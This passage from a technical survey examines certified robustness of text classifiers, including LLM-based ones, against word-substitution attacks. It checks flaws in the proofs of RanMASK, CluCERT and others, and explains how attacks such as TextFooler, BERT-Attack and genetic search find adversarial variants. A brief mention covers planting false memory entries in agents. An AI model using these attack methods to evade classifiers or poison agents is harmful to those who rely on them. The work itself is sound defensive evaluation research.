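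This bound is correct and tighter than the one with Δ alone. But β depends on which positions the attacker chooses, and a certificate must cover the worst choice. The researchers instead estimated β for randomly chosen positions. The average was almost identical to p_y(x), the overall share of correct votes, and they used p_y(x) in place of β from then on.

The agreement isn't evidence that the substitution is safe, because it gives no information about the worst set. Every copy shows the same number of words, so each overlaps with the same number of possible sets of changed positions. The average of β over all such sets therefore equals p_y(x) exactly, for any classifier and any number of changed words. Any difference between the two in the experiment could only come from sampling error.

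Suppose a 20-word review has one decisive word, and each copy shows eight words. The decisive word is visible in 40% of the copies, and f gets all of these right. It also gets three quarters of the other copies right, so the correct class has 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 of the votes. With β = 0.85, the guaranteed share after one change is

0.85 − 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.51

and the method issues a certificate. If the attacker changes the decisive word and f then errs on every copy that shows it, only 0.45 remains and the vote is wrong. For that position, the true β is 1.

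The verifier computes the estimate from the original text, so the attacker cannot alter it but can choose a position for which it is too low. Setting β to 1 restores the guarantee. In the earlier example with two visible words and a lower bound of 0.80, the estimated factor would certify four words instead of three. For a single changed word, the verifier could instead estimate β separately for each of the n positions and use the largest upper confidence bound, dividing α to allow for the extra estimates.

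Another problem with RanMASK's published radii is that the printed algorithm returns a value one higher than the largest it certifies. It starts with d = 0, adds 1 while the condition holds, and returns the first value that fails. On SST-2 with 20% of words hidden, Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of one word. That radius cannot have come from the theorem, because one changed word would be visible in about 80% of the copies, leaving even a unanimous vote with a guaranteed share of about 20%.

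When Huang, Marchant and colleagues trained and certified RanMASK themselves on AG News, they found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 words with 80%, 90% and 95% of words hidden, compared with 3, 5 and 5 in the original paper. Differences in training could explain some of this, but the gap is exactly one word in all three cases, which fits an off-by-one error in the algorithm. RanMASK's best-known results, five words on AG News and two on SST-2, are therefore probably each one word too high.

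One variant of RanMASK uses a language model to choose which words to hide. It tends to hide improbable words, because an attacker is more likely to have inserted them. This can help in practice, but the proof no longer applies, since an edit now changes the probability of each mask as well as the words under it. The researchers used this variant only in tests against attacks.

### Votes over synonyms

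In SAFER, Ye and colleagues draw each word of a copy from the original word's pool, with equal probabilities. If an attacker replaces the word w with a synonym w′, the draw comes from a different pool. When the two pools have equal size and share a proportion q of their words, the two draws can be paired so that they agree with probability q. The theorem uses the smallest overlap between the word's pool and those of its synonyms:

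q_w = min |P_w ∩ P_w′| / |P_w|, over all synonyms w′

For up to R changed words, the copies agree everywhere with a probability of at least the product of the R smallest overlaps in the text. Each vote share therefore moves by at most

1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

and the verifier certifies the text if the correct class leads by more than twice this amount. Suppose each pool has 100 words and shares 98 with the pool of any synonym. If the correct class has at least 90% of the votes in a two-class task, the certificate covers 25 changed words, since 1 − 0.98²⁵ is just below 0.40.

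That would not be enough for a long review in which every word may change, but many substitutions don't weaken the guarantee. When a word's chain of synonyms leads to no more than K words in total, the pool contains the whole group. All the synonyms then have the same pool, so q is 1 and exchanging them doesn't affect the vote. In effect, SAFER merges the small groups of synonyms, and only substitutions in groups too large to merge weaken the guarantee.

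On IMDB, SAFER gave a CNN a certified accuracy of 81.16%, only slightly above the 79.74% from interval bound propagation with the same synonyms. A character-level network reached 82.03%. Certified accuracy was much lower for every method on Amazon reviews, where the CNN reached 24.92% with SAFER and 14.00% with interval bound propagation.

Ye and colleagues also proved that no method can correctly certify more from the same votes and copies without further information about the classifier. For any observed vote shares of the two leading classes, some classifier with those shares loses the full amount that their bound allows.

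WordDP, which Wang, Tang and colleagues presented in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (2021), also votes over substitutions but bounds ratios instead of differences. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics in such a way that no single person's data affects them much. WordDP applies it to words, drawing the replacements so that an allowed substitution multiplies the probability of any copy by at most e^ε. The correct class's share can then fall by a factor of at most e^ε, and a rival's can grow by at most the same factor. The certificate holds if

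p_y(x) > e^(2ε) · p_j(x) for every other class j

For ε = 0.5 and two classes, the correct class needs more than 73% of the votes. A smaller ε lowers this threshold but requires the copies to be more random, which makes them harder to classify. As with SAFER, the guarantee holds only for the substitutions the defender planned for. Wang, Tang and colleagues reported that their method was more accurate than an earlier certified method and ran at more than 30 times the speed.

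### Noise on vectors

CISS, by Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), converts the text into a vector inside the network and adds random noise from a normal distribution to that vector. A theorem from image classification then gives a radius within which the vote cannot change:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_j))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_j is the strongest rival's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 90% of the votes against 10%, the radius is 1.28σ. The radius is a Euclidean distance, so it certifies a set of word substitutions only with a separate proof that none of them moves the vector further than r. CISS also needs access to the model's internals, because a user who can only submit text cannot add the noise. On Yelp reviews, it certified just under seven percentage points more than the next best method.

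Text-CRS, the method of Zhang, Hong and colleagues, covers synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion of words. It describes each edit as a rearrangement of positions combined with a change to the word vectors, and chooses a type of noise to suit it. For synonyms, it adds noise from a staircase-shaped distribution to the vectors. For reordering, it shuffles the words at random. It combines shuffling with normally distributed noise for insertions and with random removal of words for deletions.

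Each kind of edit has its own theorem and its own radius, so a certificate for reordering does not cover synonyms. The paper also presents what it calls the first benchmark of certified accuracy and radius for all four kinds of edit, and reports better results on synonyms than earlier methods. Because the radii are in different units, the benchmark can compare methods on one kind of edit but cannot rank the edits by difficulty.

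Huang, Marchant and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their comparison because its certified radius under edit distance is zero for any text longer than two words. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, so an edit-distance certificate has to cover every mixture of the three. This is a fair reason to exclude Text-CRS from a test of edit distance, but it doesn't make the narrower certificates wrong.

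### Deleting words to certify edit distance

CERT-ED makes its copies by deleting each word independently with a fixed probability p. Deletion doesn't mark where a word was, so if an attacker inserts a word and the random process deletes it, the remaining copy could just as well have come from the original text. With masking, copies of texts of different lengths never match, because a mask symbol remains where each removed word was.

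For r substitutions, the random process deletes all the changed words with probability pʳ, and each vote share moves by at most 1 − pʳ. Insertions and deletions are more complicated, since a copy may be more likely to arise from one text than from the other. Huang, Marchant and colleagues allow for this and prove that substitutions are the worst case. One formula therefore covers any mixture of edits:

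r = ⌊log_p(1 − (p_y − p_j)/2)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down, p_y is a lower bound on the correct class's share and p_j an upper bound on that of its strongest rival. With p = 0.9 and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 5.

The deletion probability p also limits how many edits can be certified. Even a unanimous vote certifies only three edits when p = 0.8, six when p = 0.9 and 13 when p = 0.95. On a dataset of spam emails, the median certified radii at these settings were 3, 6 and 10, so at least half of the emails reached the maximum at the first two settings. For those emails, the deletion probability, rather than the classifier, limited the radius. On IMDB with p = 0.9, the median radius was two edits and clean accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% for the model without voting.

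The method assumes nothing about the replacement words. CERT-ED had higher clean accuracy than RanMASK on four of five datasets, and its certificates covered more variants. CERT-ED was also about three times as fast, because copies with deleted words are shorter. RanMASK did better on AG News, which has the shortest texts, perhaps because the mask symbols preserve information about length and position.

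### Large language models

Because voting needs only a model's answers, it also works for large language models behind a commercial interface. But these models are rarely trained on texts with most of the words hidden, so SelfDenoise, by Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), has the model fill in the hidden words before classifying each copy.

The masking proof still holds because the language model sees only the masked copy when it writes the missing words, so filling in and classifying together form a new base classifier f. If no changed word is visible, the original and the variant give f the same input. The filling can be random, provided that it follows the same probabilities whenever the masked copy is the same. A poor guess about a missing word can lose votes, but it cannot make the certificate false. SelfDenoise therefore has the same guarantee as masking alone, as long as the verifier doesn't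 shrink Δ by an estimated factor.

The same reasoning can be used to check any more elaborate method. A step that uses only the masked copy is part of the base classifier, so it does not invalidate the proof. If a step uses the full text, an attacker's edits may change its result, and the proof has to account for that.

*CluCERT* (December 2025) has several steps of the second kind. It first shortens the text, then hides random words and replaces them with synonyms. It discards copies that are too different from the input, groups the rest by meaning, and counts only the votes from the largest group. With GPT-3.5 as the base classifier and 1,000 copies of each text, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, compared with 1.38 for SelfDenoise and 1.24 for RanMASK. On AG News it was 3.51, compared with 3.08 and 2.78. The paper also reports an average radius of 1.16 on GSM8K, a set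 of school mathematics problems.

The certificate rests on a theorem much like RanMASK's, with a factor γ in place of β:

|p_c(x) − p_c(x′)| ≤ γ · Δ

The proof defines γ as the largest probability, over all texts, variants and masks with a visible change, that the two copies receive different labels. If the classifier always gives the same copy the same label, this probability is either 0 or 1 in each case, so γ is 1 if a visible change ever alters a label. But the method sets γ to the correct class's vote share, on the assumption that f's answer is independent of whether a changed position is visible. An attacker who picks the decisive word violates that assumption, as with β, so the reported radius can be too large.

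This shortcut has a further flaw when there are more than two classes. Suppose the correct class has 60% of the votes, its strongest rival has 20%, and Δ is 0.30. The lead of 0.40 exceeds 2 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.36, so the method issues a certificate. But if all the affected copies switch from the correct class to the rival, the rival wins by 50% to 30%. The number of votes the rival gains depends on the answers to the attacker's text, which can't be worked out from the vote on the original.

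**Synonyms as fillers.** The proof assumes that the original and the variant produce the same copy whenever no changed word is visible. But the pipeline fills each hidden position with a synonym of the hidden word. If an attacker changes "good" to "decent", the copies that hide this word contain synonyms of "decent" instead of synonyms of "good". The edit can therefore affect every copy, not just the share Δ, so the main step of the proof fails.

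SAFER's overlap term could fix this. If each copy keeps 10% of the original words, and the pools of the old and new word share 80% of their members, the probability that one changed word leaves a copy unaffected is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the vote can shift by 0.28 instead of 0.10. The fillers also appear to account for most of the reported improvement over RanMASK, since the average radius on SST-2 was already 1.51 without the grouping step.

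**Shortening the text.** A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps only the highest-ranked ones. The certified radius counts changes to this shortened text, as the paper acknowledges, but an attacker edits the full text. One edit can alter the ranking, so that a new word enters the shortened text and another drops out. If the new word enters at position 3 and the old eighth word drops out, all six positions from 3 to 8 contain different words, which is more than a certificate for two or three words covers. The certificate would be valid against an attacker who could edit only the shortened text. The method could protect the full text by masking first and then shortening each copy separately, but this would require many more calls to the language model.

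The comparison figures for RanMASK and SelfDenoise have the same limitation, because the experiments applied the shortening step to them as well.

The theorem is about the vote over all copies, but the method keeps only the largest group, and the certificate uses the share of correct labels within it. An edit can therefore change the answer even when that share looks large enough to prevent it. Suppose the largest group has 400 of 1,000 copies, 360 of them with the correct label, and a second group has 350, 70 of them with the correct label. The share in the largest group is 90%. If an edit moves 100 copies from the first group to the second, the second becomes the largest, with 450 copies. At most 170 of them have the correct label, and the answer changes.

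The paper's second theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows that the formula returns a larger radius if grouping raises the correct class's share and lowers every other class's, but not that the formula still applies. The filter that discards dissimilar copies has a similar weakness, because it compares each copy with the full input, which the attacker can edit.

*CluCERT* may still make a model harder to attack. In tests with the open model Vicuna on SST-2, the TextBugger attack succeeded against 41.3% of texts with CluCERT and 52.3% with RanMASK. But CluCERT's radii are estimates of robustness, not proofs, so a benchmark shouldn't count them towards certified accuracy.

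### Certificates that attacks broke

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested RanMASK and SelfDenoise on mixture-of-experts models. These language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. RanMASK certified 89% to 94% of 100 sentences from SST-2, depending on the model. Attacks within the certified radius then broke 33% to 39% of those certificates. One attack succeeded by changing only "honest" to "franco".

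The masking proof allows f to be any function from texts to labels, including a model that chooses its experts according to the text. The researchers blame the routing because an edit can change which experts the model uses, but they are mistaken about smoothing when they argue that existing methods assume a fixed path through the network.

A simpler explanation is that the experiments hid only 20% of the words. A single changed word is then visible in about 80% of the copies, so the theorem cannot certify even a unanimous vote, with or without RanMASK's estimated factor. All the broken certificates were therefore invalid from the start. RanMASK's algorithm, as printed, would produce this pattern because it returns a radius of one for nearly every text that the vote classifies correctly.

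The proposed remedy, CertMoE, also requires that the experts chosen for a changed text stay within a larger approved pool. With RanMASK on one model, this requirement reduced the share of certified texts from 94% to 64% and the share of broken certificates from 33% to 6%. In some other combinations, the attacks broke no certificates. But the final step again hides 20% of the words and uses an estimated factor, so the theorem does not support these certificates either. The added requirement probably helps by selecting texts on which the model is more stable.

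*SMSR* (2026) extends the masking argument from text classification to language-model agents that store notes from earlier conversations. Stored entries take the place of words, and the attacker can plant a limited number of false entries among those the agent might retrieve. The counting argument still applies because it depends only on how many of the hidden items the attacker can change, not on what they are.

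## Running attacks that test the same claim

When a verifier fails to certify a text, an attack can still show that the classifier is not robust on it by finding a permitted variant that the classifier gets wrong. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) divides such an attack into four parts: a goal, a source of replacements, constraints on the altered text, and a search algorithm. The source and the constraints determine which texts the attack can reach. A benchmark's lists S(x, i) already fix these texts, so the benchmark needs only the search algorithm. But published attacks include all four parts, and researchers often run them unchanged.

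### How the searches work

Most attacks query the classifier with variants of a text, looking for substitutions that lower its score for the correct class. Greedy search tries every permitted replacement at every position, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats from the new text. With W words and T replacements for each, a round takes up to W × T queries and there can be W rounds, so the maximum number of queries grows with the square of the text's length.

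Ranking the words first takes much less computation. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn to measure how far the score falls, then goes through the words once, from the most to the least influential. If a replacement changes the answer, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. PWWS ranks each word by how much the score changes when an unknown-word token replaces it, multiplied by the largest change that any permitted replacement achieves.

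A single pass can miss errors that need two changes together. Suppose the correct class scores 70%, one replacement alone raises the score to 72%, another alone raises it to 71%, and both together lower it to 45%. TextFooler rejects both because neither lowers the score on its own. Beam search keeps the best b texts after each round instead of only one, so it finds this error if either single change is among them.

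Genetic search, which Alzantot and colleagues introduced for this task, repeatedly combines pairs of variants from a population, favouring the more damaging ones. In each round, it then changes one random word in each new text to its most damaging replacement. Jia and colleagues ran it with 60 variants for 40 rounds. With eight neighbours per word, the search tests at most about 19,000 texts per review, while the median review has 10³¹ variants. The attack took over three hours on 1,000 reviews.

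Particle swarm search, from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, also uses 60 variants but doesn't breed them. It records each variant's most damaging form so far and the most damaging form overall. In each round, a variant may copy words from its own best form, then from the overall best, and then may change at random. Variants are more likely to copy from their own best forms in early rounds, which spreads the search out, and from the overall best in later rounds.

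BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) differs from TextFooler mainly in where its replacement words come from. BERT generates them from the whole text, including the word to be replaced, because hiding "cat" in "I like the cat" would make "dog" just as likely. The search is a single greedy pass like TextFooler's, but it ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. In a benchmark with fixed substitution lists, this ranking is therefore almost the only difference between the two attacks.

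These attacks need the classifier's scores but not its weights. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the predicted label. The attack picks 30% of the positions at random and inserts random synonyms there until the label changes, then restores original words as long as the answer stays wrong. A benchmark can skip the restoration, because any error inside the set counts, however many words were changed. An evaluator who has the weights for interval bounds can also use them in the attack. Yoo and colleagues, for example, also tested a ranking based on gradients.

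### When the result is an upper bound

An attack gives a valid upper bound only if every successful variant belongs to B(x) and fools the classifier that the verifier examined. Jia and colleagues met both conditions by having the genetic search draw substitutions from the lists they certified. When both conditions hold, a confirmed success on a certified text means that the certificate is wrong.

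An attack that uses different synonyms from the certificate can push accuracy below the certified figure without refuting it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, attacked SAFER with BERT on IMDB using TextFooler, and accuracy fell to 39.5%, far below the certified 87.35%. But they deliberately took the attack's synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defence's from ordinary GloVe vectors. Their classifier also averaged the scores of 16 random copies, whereas SAFER's certificate applies to a vote. The 39.5% therefore shows what may happen when an attacker uses other words, but it is not an upper bound on the accuracy that Ye and colleagues certified. On AG News, switching the defence to the attacker's synonym list was enough to raise accuracy under the same attack from 31.8% to 46.6%.

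Discarding successful attacks that fall outside the set makes the bound valid again but leaves the attack weak. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours per word and stops at its first success, so it may change the prediction with a forbidden word and never look for a permitted one that does the same. It's better to make TextFooler draw its substitutes from S(x, i) from the start.

The opposite mistake is to search only a small part of the set, which leaves the bound valid but loose. Li, Xu and colleagues let their attacks change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, which is 20 words in a review of 200. If 60 words in such a review have one permitted synonym each, only about 0.7% of the variants change 20 words or fewer. The genetic attack in the *TextAttack* library caps the changes at 20% and stops after 20 rounds, half as many as Jia and colleagues used.

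A limit on changed words would probably inflate the accuracy measured under attack more for an ordinary model than for one with certified training. Jia and colleagues found that their genetic attack either broke a CNN with certified training by changing a couple of words or failed. Against the ordinary CNN, some successful attacks needed many more changes, 15 in one review.

Li, Xu and colleagues also limited the number of queries, arguing that unlimited queries are unfair to defenders because almost no model can withstand them. A limit is reasonable when simulating an attacker whom a website would eventually block. But a certificate covers every variant, however many queries it takes to find, so when comparing attacked accuracy with certified accuracy, the only good reason to limit queries is to save computation.

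### Character edits against word certificates

The DeepWordBug attack introduces typos, such as "flim" for "film". A certificate for substitutions from a synonym list doesn't cover "flim", so a model's mistake on "flim" doesn't count against the certificate. If DeepWordBug finds no mistakes, that isn't evidence about how the model handles synonyms either.

Certificates like RanMASK's cover misspellings, so a successful DeepWordBug attack counts against them if it changes no more words than the certified radius allows and doesn't split or join words.

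*CluCERT* defines its certificate in the same way, so attacks that introduce typing errors can test it. But its tests used DeepWordBug and TextBugger with the default settings of the TextAttack library, which don't limit the attack to the radius certified for each text. The certificates are also for GPT-3.5, while the attacks were on Vicuna. DeepWordBug succeeded on 31.2% of SST-2 texts with CluCERT and 47.4% with RanMASK. These figures compare the defences on Vicuna, but they don't bound the robust accuracy of GPT-3.5 or test any of the published radii.

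An evaluator can get bounds for every radius from one run of an attack by recording the fewest word changes the attack used to break each text. Attack accuracy for two changed words is then the share of texts that the classifier got right and the attack did not break with two or fewer changes. An attack that stops at its first success may miss a way to break the text with fewer changes, so the bound can be loose, but it is still valid.

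### Attacking a vote

An attack on a smoothed classifier has to change the outcome of a vote, so each query requires many classifier calls. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review when it attacked ordinary BERT. If each query is a vote over 100 copies, the same search takes an average of 113,400 classifier calls per review.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues used an estimated 200 days of GPU time on their attacks, about 19 times as much as on certification, although they attacked only 1,000 texts per dataset. To save time, they used 100 copies per vote instead of 1,000 and stopped each attack after ten minutes, counting a timeout as a failed attack. On SatNews, a dataset of long news articles, every run of the Clare attack timed out. CERT-ED's accuracy under that attack was therefore the same as its clean accuracy, 93.2%, which is a valid upper bound but not evidence of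 robustness.

Time limits also make an attack stronger against faster classifiers. On AG News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED but 4,253 to the slower RanMASK. Accuracy under attack was 67.9% for CERT-ED and 77.3% for RanMASK, but some of that difference may come from the extra queries.

Sampling noise in a vote can also create false successes. Suppose the correct class has exactly 60% of the vote on a review and on all its variants, so the exact vote is never wrong. In a sample of 100 copies, the correct class still receives fewer than 50 votes about 1.7% of the time. An attack that submits 200 variants then has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If the evaluator counts that answer as a success, attack accuracy can fall below certified accuracy even though every certificate is valid. To avoid this, the evaluator can classify each apparent success again with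 a large, fresh set of copies and count it only if the correct class clearly loses.

Counting votes can also hide the score changes that guide an attack's search. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when Li, Xu and colleagues averaged the scores of the copies, but 78.6% when they counted votes. The same change raised RanMASK's accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6% with 5% of the words hidden. With so few words hidden, nearly all copies receive the same label, so the vote stays close to unanimous whichever word the attack changes. When the score doesn't drop, TextFooler stops trying to replace that word. With 90% hidden, the copies disagree more often, and accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 47.9%.

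Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should average the scores when testing a defence. Averaging helps an attack search because the average score responds to small changes. But a benchmark's certificates apply to the vote, so an attack judged by the average would test a different claim. An attack can instead search for variants that lower the average score and then check whether they change the vote. The search can use any measure as a guide, because the bound depends only on whether the variants it finds are real errors.

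The attack in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) targets a classifier that judges whether a text and an image together are safe. It alters the text and the image in turn to raise the estimated share of "safe" votes, which is the quantity the certificate bounds. Its text edits add words at the end, so it would need a different search step for synonyms.

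It takes less computation to attack a model that doesn't use voting and then test the successful variants on the voting classifier. Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran both this transferred attack and a direct one on AG News, with very different results. When TextFooler attacked CERT-ED directly, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.1%. The transferred attack used only texts on which TextFooler had fooled an ordinary RoBERTa. CERT-ED classified 94.2% of these correctly in their original form and 89.7% after the changes.

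The two tests cover different texts, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but the attack that caused a 36-point drop is almost certainly stronger than the one that caused a drop of less than five. A transferred attack tries only one variant per text, chosen for its effect on another model. Here, that model was not the base classifier used in the vote, which had been trained on texts with deleted words. Transferred variants that stay inside the set still give a valid bound, and they are good starting points for a direct search.

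### How strong the searches are

Papers that introduce an attack usually compare whole attacks rather than search methods alone. Li, Ma and colleagues report that BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, compared with 13.6% and 1,134 queries for TextFooler, and 45.7% and 6,493 queries for the genetic attack. Since each attack used its own substitute words and constraints, these figures don't show which search method is best.

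Yoo and colleagues removed this confusion by running all the searches on the same sets. The table gives some of their BERT results as the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. The sets come from counter-fitted neighbours for Yelp and SNLI, and from HowNet for the film-review sentences.

| Search | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences | SNLI |
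|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 53.6% (59) | 18.5% (22) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 73.6% (205) | 19.8% (26) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 78.6% (214) | 19.8% (7) |
| Beam, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 81.2% (632) | 20.1% (18) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 80.0% (1,670) | 20.0% (78) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 82.4% (2,039) | 20.1% (1,248) |

On the long Yelp reviews, TextFooler's search, ranking by deletion, succeeded 13.5 percentage points less often than particle swarm search. The gap was almost 29 points on the film-review sentences, where HowNet permits many more replacements. On SNLI, all six searches were within two points of each other, which suggests that they found nearly all the errors in these small sets.

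Genetic search did poorly for its cost. By Yoo and colleagues' count, it used more queries than beam search with b = 8 in 11 of 15 comparisons and succeeded more often in only one. This matters for certified benchmarks, because the attack accuracies of Jia and colleagues all come from genetic search. (How much of the gap a better search would close is a separate question.)

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts and a ranking method for long ones when time is limited. An evaluator who wants the tightest possible bound should spend the extra time on beam or particle swarm search for long texts too.

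For many short texts, a computer can test every variant. A nine-word hypothesis with three options for every word has 3⁹ = 19,683 variants, fewer than the average number of queries particle swarm search used per successful attack on Yelp. With nine options for every word, there would be 387 million, so it is sensible to test every variant when the set is small enough and use beam search otherwise.

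No single attack is enough to rank defences. On AG News, Li, Xu and colleagues compared RanMASK with FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training that alters the word vectors. FreeLB++ had higher accuracy under TextFooler (51.5% to 37.9%), but RanMASK had higher accuracy under BERT-Attack (49.5% to 41.8%). More recent tests have not always used stronger attacks. *CluCERT*, from December 2025, relied on two attacks from 2018.

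### A checklist for the attack

1. Set: use the lists S(x, i) as the only source of replacements and switch off the attack's own filters and word limits. If the certificate limits the number of changed words, give the attack the same limit. Afterwards, look up every word of every successful variant.
2. Target: attack the classifier that the verifier examined, with the same weights, preprocessing and voting rule. For a voting classifier, confirm each success with fresh copies.
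3. Query budget: set the limit in queries, not minutes, and report attack accuracy at several budgets. If it is still falling at the largest one, a longer search would probably lower it further. List timeouts separately.
4. Restarts: genetic and particle swarm search depend on chance, so run them several times with different random seeds. A text counts as broken if any run breaks it.
5. Combination: run several different searches and combine them text by text. Suppose a classifier gets all of 100 reviews right, one attack breaks the first 20 and another breaks the last 20. Each attack alone gives an accuracy of 80%, but only 60 reviews survive both, so the upper bound is 60%.

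## How large the gap is and what causes it

Jia and colleagues measured the certified-empirical gap by running one verifier and one genetic attack on models with ordinary training, certified training and augmentation, which adds four random variants of each training text. On IMDB, they tested 1,000 random reviews:

| Training | Model | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
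| Ordinary | Bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% | 8.8 |
| Ordinary | CNN | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| Ordinary | LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 6.9 |
| Augmentation | Bag of words | 34.6% | 3.5% | 31.1 |
| Augmentation | CNN | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9 |
| Augmentation | LSTM | 33.0% | 0.0% | 33.0 |
| Certified | Bag of words | 70.5% | 68.9% | 1.6 |
| Certified | CNN | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8 |
| Certified | LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% | 1.7 |

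The SNLI tests covered all 9,824 sentence pairs. The attention model in this table compares the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis.

| Training | Model | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bag of words | 40.5% | 2.3% | 38.2 |
| Ordinary | Attention | 40.3% | 1.4% | 38.9 |
| Augmentation | Bag of words | 68.5% | 7.7% | 60.8 |
| Augmentation | Attention | 70.8% | 1.4% | 69.4 |
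| Certified | Bag of words | 75.0% | 72.7% | 2.3 |
| Certified | Attention | 73.7% | 72.4% | 1.3 |

The ACL Anthology website, which hosts the paper by Jia and colleagues, shows an abstract with different IMDB figures, giving accuracy under attack as 12% after ordinary training and 41% after augmentation. The abstract in the published PDF gives 8% and 35%, and the PDF's tables are identical to those in the preprint. The website's figures may come from an earlier draft, so the tables are the ones to cite.

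### What a small or a large gap means

The 0.8-point gap for the CNN with certified training is eight reviews out of 1,000. In another sample of 1,000, the share of undecided reviews could plausibly range from 0.3% to 1.6%. The other two models with certified training have 16 and 17 undecided reviews, too few to rank the three models by gap size. The CNN's certified accuracy of 74.2% has a sampling error of about 2.7 points either way, so the choice of reviews affects it more than the verifier's imprecision does.

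The gap between certified and attacked accuracy is small because the training made the network easy to verify. An ordinary model may be robust on many more texts than the verifier can prove, and its gap doesn't show whether the verifier failed to certify robust texts or the attack failed to find substitutions that change the prediction.

The gap can also be small because the model resists the attack poorly, since the gap can never exceed attack accuracy. The ordinary CNN has a smaller gap than the augmented one because the attack succeeded on nearly every review. It helps to compare the share of reviews surviving the attack that the verifier proved robust: 742 of 750 for certified training, 3 of 352 for augmentation and 1 of 79 for ordinary training.

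A classifier that ignores its input has no gap between certified and attacked accuracy. When Xie and Alanwar applied certified training to an LSTM, it learned to give every review the same label, and its clean and certified accuracy were both 47.4%. Its attacked accuracy was lower, at 46.0%, only because they attacked the first 100 reviews but certified 1,000.

Even when the gaps are wide, the bounds can sometimes show which training method makes a model more robust. Ordinary training gives the CNN in the IMDB table a robust accuracy of at most 7.9%, and certified training gives it at least 74.2%, so the improvement on those reviews is at least 66.3 points. With augmentation, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, which overlaps with the range for ordinary training. The table therefore doesn't prove that augmentation made the CNN more robust, although it did make errors harder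 for the genetic attack to find.

### The price in clean accuracy

The CNN's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% with certified training. Combining these rounded figures with the table gives an approximate account of 1,000 reviews:

| Result | Ordinary training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in its original form | 110 | 190 |
| Broken by the attack | 811 | 60 |
| Undecided | 78 | 8 |
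| Proved robust | 1 | 742 |

Certified training gives about 80 fewer correct answers on unmodified reviews but 741 more proofs of robustness. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely someone is to choose the worst replacements deliberately. Jia and colleagues also varied the weight that certified training gives to robustness and tried augmentation with up to 64 random variants per text, but augmentation never came close to certified training's accuracy under attack. The errors that remained after certified training were mostly on reviews where the model had low confidence even before any words were replaced. Its confidence in the correct class was above 70% for only 14% of these errors, compared with 92% for the ordinary model's errors.

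The loss of clean accuracy from certified training varies between tasks. Huang and colleagues found that certified training lowered clean accuracy on AG News by 1.9 points and raised exact robust accuracy against two typing errors by 22 points. For synonym substitutions in single sentences from film reviews, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points and raised exact robust accuracy by 6.7 points.

The training schedule also affects how much clean accuracy is lost to certified training. Xie and Alanwar trained a simplified recurrent network that reached 86.0% clean accuracy on IMDB with ordinary training. Their first recipe for certified training reduced this to 67.6%, but a second, modelled on the gradual schedule of Jia and colleagues, kept it at about 84%. A large loss can therefore be an avoidable result of poor training.

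Certificates take much less computing time than attacks. On the CNN with certified training, the genetic attack took over 2,000 times as long as the verifier (more than three hours compared with five seconds).

### Exhaustive testing on short texts

Robust accuracy divides the gap into two parts:

attack − certified = (attack − robust) + (robust − certified)

The first part consists of errors the attack missed, and the second of robust texts the verifier failed to certify. When a computer can test every variant of an undecided text, it can determine which part the text belongs to.

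Huang and colleagues did this for small convolutional networks, with up to three changes per sentence on SST and two per text on AG News. They used the HotFlip attack, which chooses damaging replacements using the network's gradients. Each cell gives attack accuracy first and exact robust accuracy second.

| Training | SST, typing errors | SST, synonyms | AG News, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
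| Ordinary | 36.5% / 10.3% | 71.3% / 69.8% | 75.4% / 65.1% |
| Augmentation | 37.8% / 13.7% | 72.7% / 71.6% | 77.5% / 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 74.9% / 25.8% | 76.8% / 74.6% | 85.5% / 81.6% |
| Certified | 73.1% / 73.1% | 77.2% / 76.5% | 87.1% / 87.1% |

If a verifier proved nothing for the two ordinary SST models, the gap for typing errors would be 36.5 points, with 26.2 due to the attack and 10.3 due to the verifier. The gap for synonyms would be 71.3 points, with only 1.5 due to the attack and 69.8 due to the verifier. The main cause would differ between two models from the same paper, and readers could not identify it from the attacked and certified accuracies alone.

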